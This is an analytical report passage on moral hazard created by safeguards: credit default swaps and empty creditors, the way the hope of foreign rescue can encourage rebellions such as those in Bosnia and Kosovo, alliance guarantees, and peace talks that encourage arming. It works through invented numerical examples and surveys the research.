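Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke (2010), in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem*, list several suspected cases. The energy company Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003 after failing to reach a deal with its creditors, many of whom held swaps. Unusually, the judge appointed a committee to represent the shareholders, because there was a reasonable chance the company was worth more than it owed. The trucking company YRC restructured its debt at the last minute around the end of 2009, after the Teamsters union threatened to protest outside the offices of hedge funds that were allegedly holding out for a swap payment.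 These cases are only suggestive, since lenders also refuse deals for other reasons, such as distrust of the company's figures.

### How insurance can help the borrower

Bolton and Oehmke argue that a tougher lender can benefit the borrower by making lending safer. In their model, a lender cannot prove in court how much cash a company has. A company that misses a payment may have no money, or it may be claiming to have none to get better terms. The following example uses their model with invented numbers.

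A company needs to borrow $87 million for a project. After a year, there is a 75% chance that the project has produced enough cash to repay the loan and a 25% chance that it has produced none. The company also learns whether its prospects are good, which has an 80% chance, or poor. The project will later earn $150 million if they are good and $100 million if they are poor. If the company does not repay, the lender can force it into bankruptcy, which for simplicity leaves both with nothing, or agree to a workout. A workout uses up 40% of the later earnings, leaving $90 million or $60 million to divide, and an uninsured lender gets half.

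Suppose the lender asks for a repayment of $96 million. A company with cash but poor prospects would have $4 million of its later earnings left after repaying. If it claims it cannot pay, it keeps its cash and gets $30 million from the workout. The lender can foresee that it would therefore collect only about $73 million on average, and that no other repayment amount would bring the average above $78 million. It refuses to lend $87 million, although the project is worth far more than that.

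Now suppose the lender holds a swap that pays $60 million if the company goes bankrupt and nothing after a workout. The lender will no longer accept less than $60 million in a workout. A company with poor prospects would then get nothing from a workout, so if it has the cash, it prefers to repay and keep $4 million. The lender receives $96 million three times in four and $60 million otherwise, an average of exactly $87 million, so it can afford to make the loan.

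The swap never pays out in this example, because the company can always pay the creditor as much as the swap would, so a fair premium would be zero. Its only effect is that the company gains nothing by claiming it can't afford to pay. An alliance can deter an attack in a similar way, by making the protected state less willing to give in.

Insurance can also make a loan cheaper when the lender would have made it anyway. If the project cost only $75 million, an uninsured lender would still lend, but would have to ask for $100 million back to make up for the times when the company falsely claimed it couldn't pay. With the same $60 million of cover, the lender could break even on a repayment of $80 million.

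### Why lenders buy too much cover

The borrower would like the lender to stop at $60 million of cover. But the lender can buy more after making the loan, and in the model it cannot commit to a limit. The table shows the outcomes, in millions of dollars, after the company misses a payment because it has no cash. The lender's average is net of a fair premium.

| Cover | Lender's receipts, poor prospects | Lender's receipts, good prospects | Lender's average | Borrower's average |
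|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 | 42 | 42 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| 90 | 90, from the swap after bankruptcy | 90 | 72 | 0 |

With $90 million of cover, the lender can demand everything a company with good prospects has to offer. A company with poor prospects can offer only $60 million, so the lender forces it into bankruptcy and collects on the swap. On average, the lender is $12 million better off than with $60 million of cover, and the borrower is $24 million worse off. The other $12 million of the borrower's loss comes from bankruptcies that a workout would have prevented.

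In the earlier take-it-or-leave-it model, a fair premium made full cover unattractive. It does not here, because the premium and the payout cancel out on average and the lender profits from the larger concessions it wins when the swap does not pay.

Competition between lenders does not protect the borrower either. Lenders that expected to buy $90 million of cover could reduce the repayment on the $87 million loan from $96 million to $92 million. That would save the borrower $3 million on average, but the tougher bargaining after a missed payment would cost it $6 million.

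The problem is worse with several lenders. Suppose two lenders have made separate, equal loans and each holds $30 million of cover. If one raises its cover to $60 million, its average receipts after a missed payment rise from $30 million to $48 million, a much larger proportional gain than a single lender could make. It gets the whole benefit when prospects are good, but the other lender bears half the loss when a workout fails.

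Lenders in the model do not always buy too much cover. With these numbers, a single lender would stop at $60 million if the chance of good prospects were below two-thirds, because with more cover it would too often miss out on a workout. Bolton and Oehmke show that the higher level of cover can be efficient if the project could not otherwise find a lender.

### Bankruptcies after swaps begin trading

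In *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2013) ran the largest test of these ideas. They identified 901 North American firms for which credit default swaps began trading between 1997 and 2009, and combined this list with records of 1,628 bankruptcies. They estimated that the start of trading raised a firm's risk of bankruptcy from 0.14% to 0.47% in monthly data. The firms' credit ratings fell by about half a notch over two years, 0.23 notches more than those of similar firms without swaps.

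Investors may start trading swaps on a firm because they already expect it to get into trouble. Subrahmanyam and colleagues tried to account for this by matching firms that were similarly likely to have swaps traded on them. They also used features of the firms' banks, such as how much the banks hedged against currency movements, to predict which firms would have swaps for reasons unrelated to their own financial health. They still found the increase in risk with both methods.

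Another reason to treat the size of the estimate with caution is that the firms in the swap group had almost by definition survived until trading began, since a firm that went bankrupt earlier would never have had swaps traded on its debt. Their risk before trading began therefore looks too low. The effect was still significant when the researchers dropped the variable that marks this group, but only 42 of the bankruptcies in their main analysis involved firms with swaps.

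Two further results are more direct evidence about empty creditors. Among 655 firms whose shares had done very badly for two years running, swap trading raised the chance of bankruptcy by about 20 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 18%. The increase was also greater where more of the swaps excluded restructuring as a credit event, because those contracts give a lender the strongest reason to refuse a workout. Other effects of swap trading, such as heavier borrowing and a larger number of lenders, could also cause bankruptcies, but they do not explain as easily why the type of contract should matter. However, traders choose the type, and they may prefer contracts that exclude restructuring when they already expect a bankruptcy.

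The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard swap contract, called the study's evidence "interesting but not conclusive" because so many other factors affect whether a firm can reach a workout.

### Do insured lenders refuse workouts?

*Do Empty Creditors Matter?* (Danis, 2013) examines bondholders' decisions about whether to accept a distressed company's offer to exchange its bonds for new ones on easier terms. Danis estimated that participation was 29% lower when credit default swaps traded on the company's debt, compared with an average participation rate of 54%. The published version covers American exchange offers from 2006 to 2011, and the online appendix lists 82 of them.

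Danis tested whether swaps were the cause by using the April 2009 change known as the Big Bang, when the standard North American contract stopped treating restructuring as a credit event. Many insured bondholders had been able to accept an exchange and still collect on their swaps, but after the change more of them would be paid only if they held out. The results supported the empty creditor explanation, but the change was gradual. Contracts that excluded restructuring made up 27% of swap quotes in 2008, 32% in 2009 and 41% in 2011, according to the appendix.

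By contrast, Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel, in *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, found no evidence that swaps made companies more likely to go bankrupt instead of restructuring their debt in a workout. They studied rated, non-financial American companies that did one or the other between January 2007 and June 2011. They did find that bondholders recovered more from workouts at companies that were more likely to have insured creditors. An earlier version of the paper suggests that these companies offered more to avoid bankruptcy.

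Danis argues that bankruptcy is a poor measure of whether lenders cooperated. A company may complete a successful exchange and then fail through bad luck, which makes the effect of swaps harder to detect. This could explain why Bedendo and colleagues found no increase in bankruptcies, but their result also fits the model without this explanation, because the lender with $60 million of cover in the example gets better terms and never causes a bankruptcy. The two studies therefore agree that insured lenders bargain harder, but differ on how often this prevents a deal.

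Evidence from Germany suggests that credit default swaps sometimes do lead creditors to refuse a deal. In *Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Micro-Data*, Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues studied a reform of German bankruptcy law that largely removed empty creditors' influence. They had data on the loans and swaps that individual banks held. After the reform, firms with swaps traded on their debt became less likely to default. This evidence is useful because the reform changed the power of empty creditors, whereas most other studies compare firms that differ in many ways.

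The evidence that borrowers gain beforehand is weaker. Bolton and Oehmke cite research by Hirtle linking banks' use of swaps to more credit and better terms on large loans. Subrahmanyam and colleagues cite a later version of that research as finding no significant increase in the supply of bank credit. They also cite Ashcraft and Santos, who found that after swap trading began, borrowing became cheaper for strong firms but more expensive for weak ones. Firms do borrow more once swaps trade on their debt, as the model predicts, but heavier debt brings its own risks. *Credit default swaps around the world* reports "little consensus" among researchers on whether swaps help or harm firms overall.

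### Disclosure and voting rules

A borrower cannot guard against insured lenders without knowing which ones they are. In 2010, according to Bolton and Oehmke, lenders had almost no duty to disclose their swaps. Even in American bankruptcy cases, committees of creditors had to report the securities they held but usually not their derivatives.

A lender that gains from bankruptcy still gains from it after disclosure, but disclosure makes it possible to write limits into a loan contract. The company in the example could make the lender promise to hold no more than $60 million of cover, which would be pointless if the company had no way to check.

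Hu and Black wanted courts to go further and tie votes to a creditor's net stake. A lender with $100 million of debt and $80 million of cover might then have only $20 million worth of votes. This would limit the lender's power to act on its incentive without changing the incentive. Bolton and Oehmke object that the limit would often come too late, because the damage occurs when a lender refuses a workout, and swaps have usually paid out by the time creditors vote in bankruptcy. Taking away votes during the workout could help if there are several lenders, but makes no sense if there is only one. If courts did this to every insured lender, they would also remove the protection against borrowers who falsely claim they can't pay, so Bolton and Oehmke would restrict it to lenders whose cover is likely to prevent a worthwhile deal.

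### Changing when swaps pay

The most direct way to remove the incentive is to make swaps pay after a workout as well as a bankruptcy. The bondholder with the $70 million offer could then accept it and collect the remaining $30 million from the seller. But the borrower could again claim it cannot pay, because the lender would have no special reason to resist.

The industry had another reason to move away from swaps that covered restructuring. Its 1999 definitions counted restructuring as a credit event, so when the lender Conseco Finance restructured its debt on terms that favoured its creditors, their swaps still paid out. Swaps that excluded restructuring then became more popular. They stopped creditors from collecting insurance on a deal that had not hurt them, but gave insured creditors a reason to refuse deals.

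Bolton and Oehmke suggest capping swap payments or requiring the borrower to approve the lender's coverage. A cap is a form of partial coverage, the standard remedy for moral hazard. In the example, a cap of $60 million would preserve the benefits of insurance and prevent the unnecessary bankruptcies. The right cap would be hard to choose in practice because it depends on how much a company with poor prospects could offer in a workout.

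Sellers of swaps can also protect themselves. In the example, a seller that owes $90 million if the company goes bankrupt could buy the loan from the lender for $90 million and negotiate its own workout. If it recovered half of the $60 million available, it would lose $60 million instead of $90 million, and the company would survive. The lender would still have a strong incentive to demand a high price, but the seller would have a reason to pay it. Bolton and Oehmke knew of no seller that had bought up debt like this, but in 2009 the Texan brokerage Amherst Holdings avoided paying several large banks by helping to repay the debt it had insured. Danis and Gamba (2019), in *Dark Knights*, documented a rise in interventions by swap investors and argued that they could partly solve the empty creditor problem. In their model, fewer firms go bankrupt and borrowing becomes cheaper.

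### The Hovnanian dispute

Investors can also cause a default. In late 2017 the American housebuilder Hovnanian arranged new financing from a firm that had bought swaps on its debt, and agreed to miss a payment that it could afford. The payment was due to one of Hovnanian's own subsidiaries, so missing it would have triggered the swaps while doing the company little harm. The sellers of the swaps would have paid, and Hovnanian and its new lender would both have gained.

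One of the sellers sued for market manipulation. Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* reports that the parties settled just before the payment deadline. According to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020), the settlement released Hovnanian from its promise not to pay, so no credit event occurred. By then the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, had publicly warned that some activities of swap investors might count as manipulation. The 2023 version of *Dark Knights* calls this warning unprecedented.

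ISDA amended its standard definitions in July 2019. Under the new wording, which Mondaq's *ISDA Launches The NTCE Protocol* quotes, a missed payment triggers a swap only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. This requirement applies only if the parties to a swap choose to include it. In September ISDA (2019) opened a protocol that let parties add it to existing contracts.

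This change limits the incentive to arrange a harmless default, because the buyer no longer gets paid for one. But the industry committee that rules on credit events now has to judge a company's financial condition as well as whether it paid. Mondaq's *ISDA's CDS Consultation* (2019) warned that this would make the committee's decisions more subjective and uncertain.

The amendment does much less about empty creditors. Shearman & Sterling's *ISDA Proposes Amendments to the 2014 ISDA Credit Derivatives Definitions* (2019) pointed out when ISDA published its draft that the new test applies only to missed payments. A lender that refuses a workout and drives a struggling company into bankruptcy can still collect on its swap.

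## Military rescue and alliance guarantees

Foreign powers sometimes protect a party that could not win a fight alone, either by intervening to save a minority from its own government or by promising in a treaty to defend a weaker state. Both kinds of protection let the weaker party hold out for more, because war would harm it less or it is more likely to win. But the stronger party can respond, and scholars disagree mainly about how it will.

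### Rebelling in the hope of rescue

After the Cold War, Western governments increasingly accepted a duty to stop states from massacring or expelling their own people. The UN General Assembly endorsed a version of this idea, the Responsibility to Protect, in 2005. Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that this norm works like an imperfect insurance policy. Most groups that suffer such violence include members who first took up arms against the state, and the hope of rescue makes rebellion seem less dangerous and more likely to succeed. But foreign help usually comes too late, or is too weak, to prevent the killing, so Kuperman concludes that the promise of rescue causes some massacres.

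He separates recklessness from fraud. Reckless rebels hope that foreign pressure will prevent retaliation. Fraudulent rebels want retaliation because they expect civilian deaths to bring in foreign forces, much as an owner might burn down a house insured for more than its value. But the owner loses his own house, whereas civilians bear most of the retaliation for a rebellion that militants chose to start.

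Kuperman relied mainly on interviews with Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders, which he checked against press reports from the time and the accounts of their political opponents. When Croatia seceded from Yugoslavia in June 1991, Serb forces seized about a third of its territory. Bosnia, a neighbouring Yugoslav republic, had a larger Serb minority and fewer weapons than Croatia. Its president, Alija Izetbegović, agreed that summer to keep Bosnia in Yugoslavia, but the Muslim leadership renounced the deal within days. In February and March 1992 the leadership twice accepted and then rejected a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence. The United States and the European Community then promised to recognise Bosnia even without cantons, and it declared independence. Within weeks Serb forces held about 70% of its territory. The war killed around 100,000 people,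 and in 1995 the Muslims accepted a division similar to the one they had rejected.

The Muslim leaders had not expected to win alone. Hasan Čengić, who secretly bought arms for them, recalled that they were "very, very, very weak". They expected to lose several thousand people, mostly civilians, before outsiders stepped in. Haris Silajdžić, later foreign minister, called the negotiations "a farce to buy legitimacy". Almost all the officials Kuperman interviewed said they had believed recognition would bring protection. They had seen an American-led coalition expel Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 and American troops protect Iraq's Kurds soon afterwards.

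American officials had encouraged Izetbegović to reject the cantons, but they never intended to promise military protection. They hoped recognition would deter the Serbs. The bluff did not deter them, and it misled the people it was supposed to protect.

In the interviews, most of the leaders said they would still have seceded even if they had known how the war would go, but only after arming better and winning more foreign support. If so, the hope of rescue affected when they seceded more than whether they did. However, leaders who had taken their people into a disastrous war may have been reluctant to say that they should have accepted the cantons.

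Kosovo's Albanians had stronger grievances. Serbia revoked the province's autonomy in 1989 and removed Albanians from most government jobs. Most of them still followed the pacifist Ibrahim Rugova for eight years, boycotting state institutions and running their own schools and clinics. In late 1997, after weapons became available from neighbouring Albania, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began repeatedly shooting Serbian police. Emrush Xhemajli, a KLA commander, told Kuperman that the attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "become more vicious".

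This time the strategy worked. Serbia's counter-insurgency killed several hundred civilians in 1998, and in October the United States forced Serbia to cease fire and withdraw troops by threatening NATO air strikes. The KLA used the pause to reoccupy territory and renew its attacks. In early 1999 the United States proposed a settlement that included a referendum on independence. The KLA signed and Serbia refused, so NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks. Serb and Yugoslav forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000 before Belgrade gave in. The rebels said they had no regrets because they had expected the harm to be worse.

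But President George H. W. Bush had already warned in December 1992 that the United States would intervene if Serbia attacked in Kosovo, and Bill Clinton repeated the warning in 1993. The Albanians still stayed peaceful for years. Kuperman's explanation is that the militants had very few weapons until 1997 and that Western statements became stronger in 1996 and 1997. That is plausible, but it means that hope of rescue was not enough to start the rebellion without guns.

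### When the government gives way

Cetinyan objected in 2002 that a government can offer more to a minority that is better protected. In Cetinyan's model of a government, a minority and an outside power, the threat of intervention changes the terms of a settlement but not the chance of war, according to Şafak's 2014 master's thesis, *Dynamics of Civil War Under the Threat of Third-Party Intervention*.

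An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government and a minority have to divide something worth 1. Alone, the minority would have a 20% chance of winning it all in a war, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.1 to the minority and 0.7 to the government, and both prefer any settlement that gives the minority between 0.1 and 0.3. Now suppose everyone knows that a foreign army would raise the minority's chance of winning to 50%. Fighting becomes worth 0.4 to each side, and both prefer any settlement that gives the minority between 0.4 and 0.6. The minority demands more and gets it, but the range of acceptable settlements is as wide as before. Even if the outsiders also bore the minority's costs, a range from 0.5 to 0.6 would remain.

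This result depends on complete information, meaning that both sides know whether the outsiders will come and how much difference they will make. Cetinyan attributes outbreaks of violence to unequal information and to commitment problems, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain.

Suppose the minority is sure of rescue but the government is sure that nobody will come. The minority insists on at least 0.4 and the government offers no more than 0.3, so they fight. With these numbers, they can't settle if the minority's estimate of the chance of rescue exceeds the government's by more than 67 percentage points. If war cost each side only 0.05, a gap of more than 33 points would prevent a settlement. The less costly war is to both sides, the smaller the disagreement about its likely course needed to cause one.

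Private assurances can cause war even if everyone draws sensible conclusions. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30% chance that outsiders have secretly promised to rescue the minority. It can offer 0.4, which the minority would accept either way, and keep 0.6. Or it can offer 0.1, which leaves it with 0.9 if there is no promise and a war worth 0.4 if there is. The smaller offer is worth 0.75 on average, more than the 0.6 it could keep safely, so the government accepts a 30% risk of war. Fearon described the same trade-off between a larger share and a higher risk in bargaining between states.

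The commitment problem appears when help is on its way. The government would get 0.7 by fighting at once but could keep no more than 0.6 after the foreign army arrived. The minority might promise to settle for 0.2 whatever happened, but it would have no reason to keep this promise once the army was there. Kuperman notes that some governments do increase their violence to destroy a rebellion before outsiders can act decisively. Others keep their violence below the level they think would trigger intervention, as Serbia apparently did at first in 1998.

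A government may also refuse to give way because it wants to discourage other groups from rebelling, or because its leaders would personally lose from a compromise. The threat of bombing made Serbia stop its offensive in October 1998, but in early 1999 it did not make Serbia accept terms under which it could lose Kosovo.

The expectation of rescue can also make the stronger side fight harder, even if the protected party behaves as before. Amegashie's *Third-Party Intervention in Conflicts and the Indirect Samaritan's Dilemma* (2009) models a conflict with two rounds of fighting. An outsider can help its ally in the second round but does not know how strong the ally's enemy is. Because help achieves less against a strong enemy, a weak one may arm heavily in the first round to look strong and discourage the outsider from helping. Fighting would then get worse before an expected rescue and ease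 once it begins.

### Whether to call it moral hazard

Robert Rauchhaus, a political scientist, thinks the term "moral hazard" is usually wrong here because moral hazard requires hidden action, like the unseen effort in Holmstrom's model, and outsiders can usually see an armed rebellion. If they can see who started the violence, they could in principle make their help depend on who did.

Rebels hide some of what they do. Bosnia's Muslim leaders armed in secret and kept negotiating partly so that Western governments would not blame them for obstructing a settlement. Şafak cites a 1998 article by Rowlands and Carment arguing that outsiders may be unable to tell who is responsible for violence because they depend on what the parties show them.

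Hidden action explains less about Kosovo. NATO intervened against Serbia even though confidential minutes of its governing council described the KLA as "the main initiator of the violence". This looks more like what economists call the Samaritan's dilemma, an idea that Amegashie traces to James Buchanan. A helper who cannot bear to refuse help encourages the behaviour that makes the help necessary. Monitoring is of little use in such cases, because the helper steps in even when it knows what happened.

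Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, agrees that the prospect of intervention might make violence more likely, but for reasons that have little to do with moral hazard. He examines the decisions of all the parties, who may disagree about how a war would go. In the example of the hopeful minority and the sceptical government, neither side is careless, because each would be right to fight if its beliefs were correct.

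In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková would keep the term "moral hazard" but redefine it to fit humanitarian intervention. Kuperman argues in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that the analogy with insurance is inexact, partly because insurance compensates people for a loss, whereas the prospect of intervention may also deter the government from inflicting it. Intervention that deters some massacres while encouraging some rebellions could save lives overall, so examples of rebellions it encouraged do not show that the policy does more harm than good.

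Arman Grigorian interprets Kosovo differently. He accepts that foreign threats can make a minority more radical, but argues that they do not fully explain escalating violence, because the government can see the same threats and adjust its own position. According to Şafak, Grigorian also argues that a rebellion encouraged by outsiders is not moral hazard, because moral hazard requires the rebels to act against the outsiders' intentions.

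Some of Kuperman's own interviews support this reading. One Albanian politician said that American and Swedish diplomats had privately told his side that they needed to fight. The settlement that Serbia rejected in 1999 would also have given NATO troops free passage throughout Yugoslavia, which makes it hard to see NATO as a neutral insurer. NATO may have resembled the airlines in the Mutual Aid Pact, which had their own reasons to want an airline facing a strike to hold out. But the reports of encouragement come from the Albanian side, and official Western policy opposed the rebellion, so the reports do not establish that Western governments wanted a war.

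### Evidence from other conflicts

Two wars cannot show how often groups hoped for rescue but stayed at peace. Kuperman also cites broader data, including a study by Harff and Gurr of 44 cases of mass killing between 1943 and 1988. In at least 30 of them, the victims' group had challenged the state's authority. This supports his claim that rebellion often precedes massacre, but it is little help in explaining why groups rebel. The cases also predate the post-Cold War norm of intervention that he blames.

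Critics of the theory point out that ethnic conflict increased from 1989 to 1993 and then declined, while the norm of intervention was gaining support. If the hope of rescue were a major cause of rebellion, one might expect conflict to have increased as that support grew. The comparison is crude, because the end of the Cold War changed many other things, but it is some evidence against a large effect.

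A 2000 study by Elbadawi and Sambanis comes closer to testing the effect of expectations. Outsiders do not choose at random which wars to join, so wars with intervention may differ in length for other reasons. According to Amegashie, the study tried to avoid this problem by using expected instead of actual intervention, and found that intervention made wars last longer. This is consistent with rebels holding out for rescue, but it does not show that the prospect of rescue leads more groups to rebel.

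Kuperman argues that Darfur, in western Sudan, shows the same pattern outside the Balkans. Most of its rebel factions rejected a peace agreement in 2006. He attributes their confidence to foreign pressure on the government and the success of an earlier rebellion in southern Sudan. But he also says the government had offered only marginal concessions, which could be reason enough to refuse.

### Alliances that deter by emboldening

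A state that promises to defend another risks entrapment, in which the protected state drags its ally into an unwanted war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, argue that allies may want to embolden each other. A state with support is more willing to fight if threatened, and a challenger that knows this may leave it alone.

In their model, two states each face a possible crisis with the same challenger. Before either knows what a war would cost it, they agree on how much aid each will give the other if war comes. When a crisis arises, the challenger can leave the target alone or threaten it with a demand. The target, which has by then learned its cost of war, either gives in or fights. The promised aid compensates the target for fighting but does not improve its chance of winning.

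Suppose a challenger demands half of a target's territory, which is worth 1. In a war for all of it, the challenger would have a 20% chance of winning and a cost of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.5. The target's cost of war is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The target keeps 0.5 if it gives way and expects 0.8 minus its cost if it fights, so without aid it fights when its cost is below 0.3. These illustrative numbers give the following results.

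| Aid promised in a war | Chance the target would fight | Challenger's average gain from a threat | Does it make the threat? | Target's average payoff | Ally's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.20 | Yes | 0.545 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.10 | Yes | 0.580 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 55% | −0.05 | No | 1 | 0 |

A promise of 0.10 makes war more likely without deterring the challenger. On average, the ally loses 0.04 and the target gains only 0.035, because the target now fights some wars that leave the two of them together worse off than if it had given way. Any promise above 0.20 deters the challenger, so the ally never has to fulfil it.

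Benson and colleagues prove that if aid could deter threats against both states, each will promise the other at least enough to deter the challenger, and they will reach agreement without delay. Partial cover is the usual remedy for moral hazard, but here it would not embolden the target enough to deter the challenger.

Aid of this kind cannot deter a challenger that would profit from a challenge even if war were certain to follow. In the example, this would be true if the challenger's cost were 0.1 instead of 0.7. Promises of aid would then only lead to more fighting, so two states in this position would not make them to each other. They might still form an alliance if the aid improved their chances of winning by more than it cost to provide.

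If aid can deter threats against only one of the two states, that state gets the aid it needs and promises to help the other in return. The exposed state never has to act on its promise, because nobody attacks its ally. When a crisis is likely to interrupt their negotiations, the model predicts that the exposed state will be promised more aid if the challenger has a better chance of defeating either of them.

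Some treaties specify the amount of support. In 1656, for example, Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses in a war, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery. Benson and colleagues also cite Poast's finding that vulnerable states often pay to secure an ally. Both facts are consistent with the model, but neither tests whether challengers are deterred because the protected state is emboldened. Additional troops could deter an attack even if they did not make the protected state more willing to fight.

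Benson and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion than Kuperman partly because the protected state in their model never makes demands. It is like the responder in this report's first model, whose protection led the proposer to ask for less. Kuperman's rebels start the confrontation, and an allied state that used its protection to press new claims would pose a similar danger. Benson and colleagues also assume that everyone knows about the promise and believes it, and they take each side's military strength before the alliance as given. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues consider intervention together with decisions to arm.

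### Limiting the guarantee

A guarantor can restrain an ally by keeping its promise of defense vague. The challenger still has to consider that the guarantor might fight, while the protected state cannot count on it. Glenn Snyder, who studied alliance politics, thought ambiguous commitments often reflected a fear of entrapment. Benson and colleagues cite a model by Zagare and Kilgour in which a guarantor deliberately leaves it uncertain whether it would fight. These theoretical and historical arguments for ambiguity do not measure how well it works.

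Kuperman doubts that more ambiguity would prevent rebellions, because humanitarian intervention is already unpredictable. NATO intervened decisively in Kosovo after about 2,000 deaths, but in Bosnia only after fifty times as many, and Rwanda received little help until its genocide was almost complete. This uncertainty did not stop the Kosovo Liberation Army from rebelling. Ambiguity can also cause a war by allowing the two sides to form different expectations about intervention.

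Outsiders could instead refuse to help groups that provoke retaliation. Kuperman proposes withholding intervention unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate, or until the rebels stop fighting and reduce their demands. Such a refusal is hard to make credible. NATO officials repeatedly said they would not become the KLA's air force, but the rebels expected pictures of suffering civilians to change the officials' minds. An exception for disproportionate retaliation may also give rebels a reason to provoke it.

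There is a little evidence that rebels do less when they expect less sympathy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments became more inclined to treat rebels as terrorists. Kuperman suggests that this may help explain why Albanian revolts in Macedonia and southern Serbia did not escalate as the one in Kosovo had. But the circumstances of those revolts differed from Kosovo's, so the comparison is weak.

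Basing aid on how a war is going can also encourage the enemy to exaggerate its strength. This happens in Amegashie's model, where the outsider observes the fighting before deciding how much aid to send. Committing to a fixed amount in advance can remove this incentive, but the outsider can then no longer adjust its aid to what it learns.

Bosnia was a discouraging test of partial support. From 1992 to 1995, outsiders sent limited humanitarian aid and carried out air strikes too weak to protect all civilians or win the war for the Muslims. This resembled coinsurance, since the Muslims still bore much of the loss from fighting. They kept fighting in the hope that outsiders would do more, and eventually the outsiders did.

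A deductible would mean that outsiders did not intervene until violence had passed a threshold. They in effect already apply one, because they rarely act until the suffering attracts international attention. But rebels may treat the threshold as a target. An Albanian negotiator recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would get no permanent diplomatic presence until it passed "the quota of five thousand deaths". The negotiator also said every Albanian had realised that more civilian deaths would bring intervention closer.

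Kuperman sees more promise in a cap, under which outsiders would help civilians but not rebels. Outsiders could provide food and shelter in camps away from the fighting and keep weapons out of the camps. But rebels might hide among the civilians, and protecting people in their homes could require a military occupation that gave the rebels the autonomy they wanted.

He also recommends rewarding groups that remain peaceful, which would give them more to lose by rebelling. NATO governments did nearly the opposite in Kosovo, largely ignoring Rugova's movement for eight years and then spending billions of dollars on intervention and reconstruction after the KLA rebelled. Several European governments did offer Serbia incentives in 1997 to restore Kosovo's autonomy, but American opposition and growing Albanian militancy undermined the effort too early to tell whether this approach would work.

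## Peace talks that encourage arming

A safeguard can also affect what the parties do before they bargain. States decide how heavily to arm long before they negotiate over a dispute, and they have some idea of how the talks will go. If they expect talks to prevent many wars, entering a dispute with a large army looks less dangerous.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models how peace talks can encourage arming. In the model, direct talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war, but they also lead more rivals to arm, and war becomes more common overall. A mediator who hears each side in private can avoid this.

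### Arming in secret

Two rivals dispute a prize worth 1. Each first decides in secret whether to buy arms. They then play the demand game from the first section, splitting anything left over equally. If they fight, the war destroys part of the prize. Each side knows its own strength and how often rivals arm in general, but not whether this rival has armed.

Suppose that war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1, that an armed side beats an unarmed one 90% of the time, and that arming reduces a side's payoff by 0.16. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the paper's formulas. Before that reduction, a war between equally armed sides is worth 0.40 to each. If only one side is armed, war is worth 0.72 to that side and 0.08 to the other.

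In the best equilibrium without talks, armed sides demand 0.72 and unarmed sides demand 0.28. An armed side and an unarmed side therefore settle, and two unarmed sides get half each. Two armed sides demand a total of 1.44 and fight. An unarmed side could bluff by demanding 0.72, which would work against another unarmed side but cause a disastrous war with an armed one.

Arming improves a side's settlement by 0.22 against either kind of opponent. Its share rises from 0.50 to 0.72 against an unarmed rival, and would rise from 0.28 to 0.50 against an armed rival if the two could settle. If two armed sides fight, each gets 0.40, which is 0.10 less than it would get by settling. Arms cost 0.16, so arming yields a net gain of 0.06 when there is no war. Arming is therefore worthwhile until an armed side's chance of war reaches 60%, where the expected loss from fighting is also 0.06.

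Without talks, an armed side fights whenever it meets another armed side, so 60% of rivals arm. Both sides are armed, and war follows, in 36% of disputes. In general, if v is what war leaves of the prize, p is an armed side's chance of beating an unarmed one and k is the cost of arming, the share of rivals that arm is

q = (pv − 1/2 − k) / ((1 − v)/2).

### What direct talks change

Suppose the rivals meet after deciding whether to arm but before making their demands. Each tells the other whether it is armed, though neither can prove it. In the simplest equilibria where talks help, both tell the truth, and two armed sides sometimes agree to split the prize equally. Talks cannot prevent every war between armed sides, because unarmed sides would then risk too little by claiming to be armed.

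Suppose talks prevent war between 10% of armed pairs. If 60% of rivals still chose to arm, the chance of war would fall from 36% to 32.4%. Armed sides would gain and unarmed sides would lose nothing, so talks are a Pareto improvement once rivals have chosen whether to arm.

But an armed side's chance of war would now be only 54%, below the 60% at which arming stops being worthwhile. More rivals therefore arm, until two-thirds of them are armed and the chance is back at 60%. The overall chance of war is then two-thirds of 60%, or 40%, which is higher than without talks.

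The risk of war that armed sides will accept depends on what arms cost and what they help a side win in negotiations, so talks do not change it. If talks make war between armed sides less likely, more rivals arm until the risk to each armed side is the same as before. More rivals then face that risk.

Someone who compared disputes between equally strong rivals would correctly find that talks prevent wars, but would miss how the talks affected the number of rivals who had armed beforehand. A later section discusses foreknowledge independence, a condition meant to keep a safeguard from influencing earlier choices in this way.

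### A mediator who keeps secrets

The mediator in the model follows a procedure based on economist Roger Myerson's work. She asks each side separately whether it is armed and then proposes a settlement. She wants only to prevent war in the current dispute and takes the amount of arming as given.

With the same numbers, she always proposes an equal split if neither side is armed. If only one side is armed, she usually proposes 0.72 for the armed side and 0.28 for the other, but about 5% of the time she proposes an equal split. If both are armed, she proposes an equal split about 8% of the time. Otherwise she gives up, and they fight.

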